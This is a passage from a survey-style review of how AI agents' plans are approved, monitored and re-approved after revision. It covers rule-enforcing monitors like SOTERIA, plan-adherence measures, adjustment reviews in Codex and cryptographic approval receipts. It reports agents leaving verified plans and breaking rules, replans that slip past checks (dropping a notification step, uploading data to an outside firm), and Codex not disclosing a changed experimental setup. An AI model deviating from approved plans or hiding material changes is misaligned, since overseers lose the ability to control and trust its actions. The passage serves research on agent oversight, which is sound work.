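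By the criteria for approved plans, the program protects the steps and their order, and it also fixes the position of Notify, which the approved plan left open. Its weakness is the method library, which consists of whatever apps the second model accepts. If the system matches the program again after a failure, an app installed since the approval could become a new way to carry out Copy.

No hostile app ran in any of the 1,054 test cases. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini (both now old), the system matched the right app in 82.1 per cent of cases and completed 75.2 per cent. These figures don't measure how often a correctly matched app did more than the user expected.

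*Kaer* (2026) describes how to revise a typed plan for a team of agents. After a failure, the planner can run a subtask again, reword its instructions, give it new capabilities or assign it to another agent. These named operations would help with approval, because a system could allow a rerun automatically but ask a person before granting a capability. Rewording is harder to classify, since new instructions can turn the subtask into a different one.

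### Enforcing rules about tool calls

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a verified plan with rules about what an agent may do. Some rules are contracts for single tools, with preconditions and postconditions. Others concern the whole sequence of calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A similar rule for the database move would be:

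for every call to wipe, there is an earlier successful call to Switch.

A rule can also demand a later call, such as a deleteUpload after every upload.

The planning model writes its plan as a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which transition the agent may take. Before the agent acts, a program verifier checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. The planning model can also use ready-made sub-plans, which the verifier treats as single tools with contracts, much like abstract tasks with declared effects. If a plan fails, the planning model gets up to eight retries, and then the system uses the best partly verified plan.

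In the ordinary mode, a monitor adds each proposed call to the record so far and blocks it if the result would break a rule. The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may call any tool. The strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't allow at that point. In an example from He et al., a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. The ordinary mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule, but the strict mode blocks it if the plan allows only the cancellation at that point.

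When the administrator blocks the direct transfer, a database agent in the strict mode can use the storage firm only if the verified plan already has a branch for it. An agent in the ordinary mode can upload the data straight away, or even skip the backup, unless a rule forbids it. In either mode, the verifier checks a new plan against the rules, not the plan it replaces. A planner could therefore drop Notify, and the new plan would still pass if no rule mentioned Notify.

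The evaluation used the ordinary mode on 207 tasks, with four models that are no longer the latest. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

| Tasks | Number | Best alternative safeguard | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 50 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail service | 114 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
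| Files, documents and terminal | 43 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

No agent using Soteria broke a rule. This result partly follows from the evaluation's design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation counts, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Blocking also reduces task completion. On the file tasks, Opus completed 30.2 per cent without any safeguard, counting runs that broke rules, and 18.6 per cent under Soteria.

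The most informative result for approval is that showing an agent a correct plan evidently doesn't make it follow the plan. In the airline tests without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times and Gemini 3 Flash 22 times, even with verified plans and sub-plans. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's violations probably came from leaving the plan, since 65 of its 68 plans passed verification in the full system.

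He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then spent a few hours per domain checking them, and ended up with between 24 and 41 rules. The checking is important, given that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning on a benchmark reported in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). That paper, a survey of 38 studies, ranks enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems.

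A rule also covers more actions if it names a capability instead of a tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring approval for any action that transmits information outside the organisation, rather than for "send external email". In the database move, such a rule would cover the upload even if the rule's author did not know about the storage firm.

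Some rules must still apply after the plan they were written for has changed. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a device-control system that keeps its record of verified progress, uncertain outcomes and remaining budgets when an agent revises its plan. Suppose a robot has put an object in a cabinet but has no evidence that the action worked. The robot must look before repeating the action under a new plan, unless there is evidence of failure and the device's contract permits a retry. But if the cabinet was open and has since closed, the robot may reopen it. The same distinction would help when a mail server crashes during Notify. The agent would have to find out who had received the notice before sending it again.

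### Scoring an agent against its declared plan

A plan that consists only of sentences can also be compared with what the agent did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household, web and programming tasks. In the main test, the model declared a plan and then received it in its instructions, but was still free to choose each action. A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as kept if every step it could match occurred in the declared order, however many other actions came in between.

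These are the percentages of runs that kept the plan, averaged over three repetitions:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (web) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which excludes the 12.1 per cent figure. Longer plans survived less often. On the household tasks, plans of six or seven steps survived in at most 21.4 per cent of runs, and longer ones almost never did.

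The numbers are less precise than they look, because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the program. An approver and an engineer reading the same record might disagree just as often.

Oota and colleagues also built separate control programs that force an agent to follow the kind of plan it declared. On the household tasks, the best program raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48 to 92 per cent, but it carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result, which nobody could do with a live database. Success is also poor evidence that an agent did what it said it would. Another control program, which hands out subtasks one by one, succeeded on 84 per cent of tasks but completed every declared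 step in only 37 per cent, so nearly half of all tasks succeeded with part of the plan undone.

A separate measure, *plan adherence*, is the number of declared steps the agent completed divided by the number it declared. Extra actions don't affect the score, so an agent that carries out all five database tasks and also sends a needless copy to the storage firm scores 5/5. Counting every extra action as a fault wouldn't work, because one sentence of a plan can take dozens of tool calls, and without a library nobody can tell which of them are extra.

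To compare this score with the other checks, suppose the plan has the five approved tasks, with a direct transfer for Copy, and nobody has labelled the data as confidential. The only two Soteria rules are that Switch must precede wipe and that deleteUpload must follow every upload.

| Revision | ACE | Soteria, strict | Soteria, ordinary | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy through the firm, then delete the upload | allows, if an app matches | blocks | allows | 5/5 |
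| Leave out BackUp | blocks | blocks | allows | 4/5 |
| Carry out Retire before Switch | blocks | blocks | blocks | 5/5 |
| Add a needless upload and delete it | blocks | blocks | allows | 5/5 |
| Add an upload and leave it there | blocks | blocks | detects at the end | 5/5 |

Adherence detects only the missing backup, although checking the order would also catch the early Retire. The two blocking columns assume that the plan stays fixed and, for ACE, that no app makes the upload internally. The strict mode even blocks closing the link after a failed transfer if the plan has no such step at that point.

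A judge model could detect more than a step count can, depending on its instructions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs the judge to check whether the agent had a good reason to replan and whether the new plan is a logical, necessary and efficient correction. Sending the data through the storage firm is arguably all three. The instructions don't cover whether the user would have to approve the new plan.

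Reminders are a less demanding way to keep agents on course. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that repeating the plan at intervals can reduce violations and improve success. It also found that a poor plan hurts performance more than having no plan, so an agent that always follows its instructions isn't ideal either.

### How much of an accepted plan survives

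Instead of asking whether the agent followed its plan, a system can measure how much of the old plan a revision keeps. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* compares three ways to revise a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable:

- In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
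- Hierarchical repair uses IPyHOPPER and no language model.
- In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

The single-disruption test had 500 cases. In 125 of them, no valid itinerary existed and the right answer was to say so. The other test had 200 solvable cases with two or three simultaneous disruptions. In the table, the methods that needed a model used Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table counts edits and preserved items only for successful repairs.

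| Method | Success, one disruption | Edits | Items kept | Success, several | Edits | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

In the 346 single-disruption cases that both methods solved, full replanning made 6.8 edits on average and hierarchical repair made one, so almost six of full replanning's edits were unnecessary. Hierarchical repair took a median of about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases. Local editing used far more language-model computation than full replanning, even though it changed less.

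A revision counted as valid if it met the traveller's original requirements, including the budget and schedule, which is a version of the results reading. Full replanning passes this test even when it replaces a hotel the traveller chose carefully. Even the smallest repair fails the approved-level rule, because the traveller saw and accepted each item and at least one has to change. The rule would allow a switch to another hotel near the station if the traveller had accepted only "a hotel near the station" rather than a particular one.

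Counting preserved items reveals unnecessary changes, but not which changes need permission. *CASCADE* (2026), an industrial replanning system, accepts a revised plan only if its distance from the original stays below a fixed limit. A plan can pass this test, or a limit on the number of edits, even if the one item it changes is one the approver considered essential.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) measures how well an agent's revised high-level plan matches one written by a human. This is closer to the question of approval, but the human plan is a reference solution. It shows one good way to do the task, not which other plans a user would accept.

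### Reviewing material adjustments

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, try to find the decisions a user should know about. Their software groups evidence from an agent's work into a graph of behaviours, and a language model uses the graph to look for consequential choices. They built this into the coding agent Codex as a set of reviews. An *adjustment review* compares what the agent did with the original requirements and plan to determine whether changes to methods, data, randomisation, budgets or validation need further checks, disclosure or the user's approval.

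In one test, Codex had to compare a new search method with saved results on 24 problems. Its normal way of running the experiment failed, so it switched to a fallback that ran the problems one at a time. The fallback also used one stream of random numbers for all the problems instead of a separate stream for each. Without the review, Codex told the user about the fallback but not about the change in random numbers. With the review, it found the change, restored the separate streams and reran the experiment. The new method still performed better, and the comparison was now fair.

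A score for completed steps misses this kind of side effect. The agent had completed every step, but the replacement worked differently. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five test cases when the review was included and in none when it was left out, although the researchers ran each version only once per case.

A tool failure or a material adjustment triggers the review at the end of the agent's response, after the agent has acted. The agent can rerun an experiment, but it can't undo the disclosure of data it has uploaded to the storage firm. For irreversible actions, the same questions would have to come before the tool call. "Material" has no exact definition, so the agent has to decide which of its own changes are material.

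False alarms are a further problem. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 samples that warranted telling the user something and 50 that didn't, for each of two kinds of material. One consisted of software whose behaviour someone had changed without breaking the existing tests. The other came from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. With the help of the graph, the models flagged these percentages:

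| Model | Changed software, warranted | Changed software, unwarranted | Real sessions, warranted | Real sessions, unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86 | 58 | 94 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 22 | 58 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 76 | 12 | 54 | 16 |

On real sessions, Luna flagged nearly everything, so a user who relied on it would see too many questions. The other two missed more than 40 per cent of the decisions that mattered, so a user who relied on either would see too few.

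### When an approval lapses

A few designs specify when an agent needs a new approval. The strictest is in *Loop Engineering* (2026), which covers coding agents. It represents an approval as a receipt that the agent can use once. The receipt is valid only if

- the person who issued it has the authority to do so,
- the target and the version match the current ones,
- the requested action is within its scope, and
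- nobody has used it and it hasn't expired.

Approval of one version of a plan doesn't carry over to the next, even if the conversation suggests that nothing has changed. This rule is easy to check and catches every recorded revision, but its effect depends on what the version covers. If it covers all nine database actions, moving Notify forward by one place voids the approval. If it covers only the five sentences, switching to the storage firm leaves the approval intact. A version that covers the five tasks, the method library and the lists of forbidden facts would suit the refinement reading, along with a certificate showing that the detailed plan belongs to that version.

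The agent must also carry out the version that the person approved. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) ties an authorisation to a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Its prototype prevents an agent from reusing a proof for another plan, but the paper leaves tying execution to the plan for later work. An agent could therefore hold a valid proof for one plan and carry out another.

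*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) ties each approval to a single action by a customer-service agent. The user sees the exact action and any consequences that need approval, and a change to either requires a new confirmation. This catches side effects that a fingerprint of the five sentences would miss, if the system can work out the consequences, but it would interrupt the approver of a long plan many times. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists reducing repeated requests as an open challenge, and suggests that a new tool call needs no new approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made.

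*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) presents the design closest to an effect profile. The user's task sets a *root contract*, and the agent may change its method as long as the change adds no effects outside that contract. For example, an agent that debugs software may read the code, edit a test and run it in isolation. If its first attempt fails, it can try another approach, but it can't change passwords or deploy the software. Every change to the plan needs a current proof before it takes effect.

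Under a contract that keeps customer data inside the company, this design would block the switch to the storage firm and allow the technician with the disk. Neither decision depends on whether the method existed at the time of approval, so the design is closer to the results reading than to the refinement reading. Like any list of effects, the contract can't exclude an effect that nobody described.

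*AESP* (2026) goes furthest in sorting changes by the approval they need, but it covers changes to an agent's spending policy rather than its plan. Raising a spending limit, widening the agent's scope or clearing the list of permitted addresses requires the owner's fingerprint or face. Adding one address, removing a time restriction or extending an expiry date requires an explicit confirmation. All these changes loosen the policy, and software can detect this by comparing two numbers or two lists. Whether "copy the database" is looser than "transfer the database directly" depends on what the agent may do under each description, which can't be determined from ordinary language alone.
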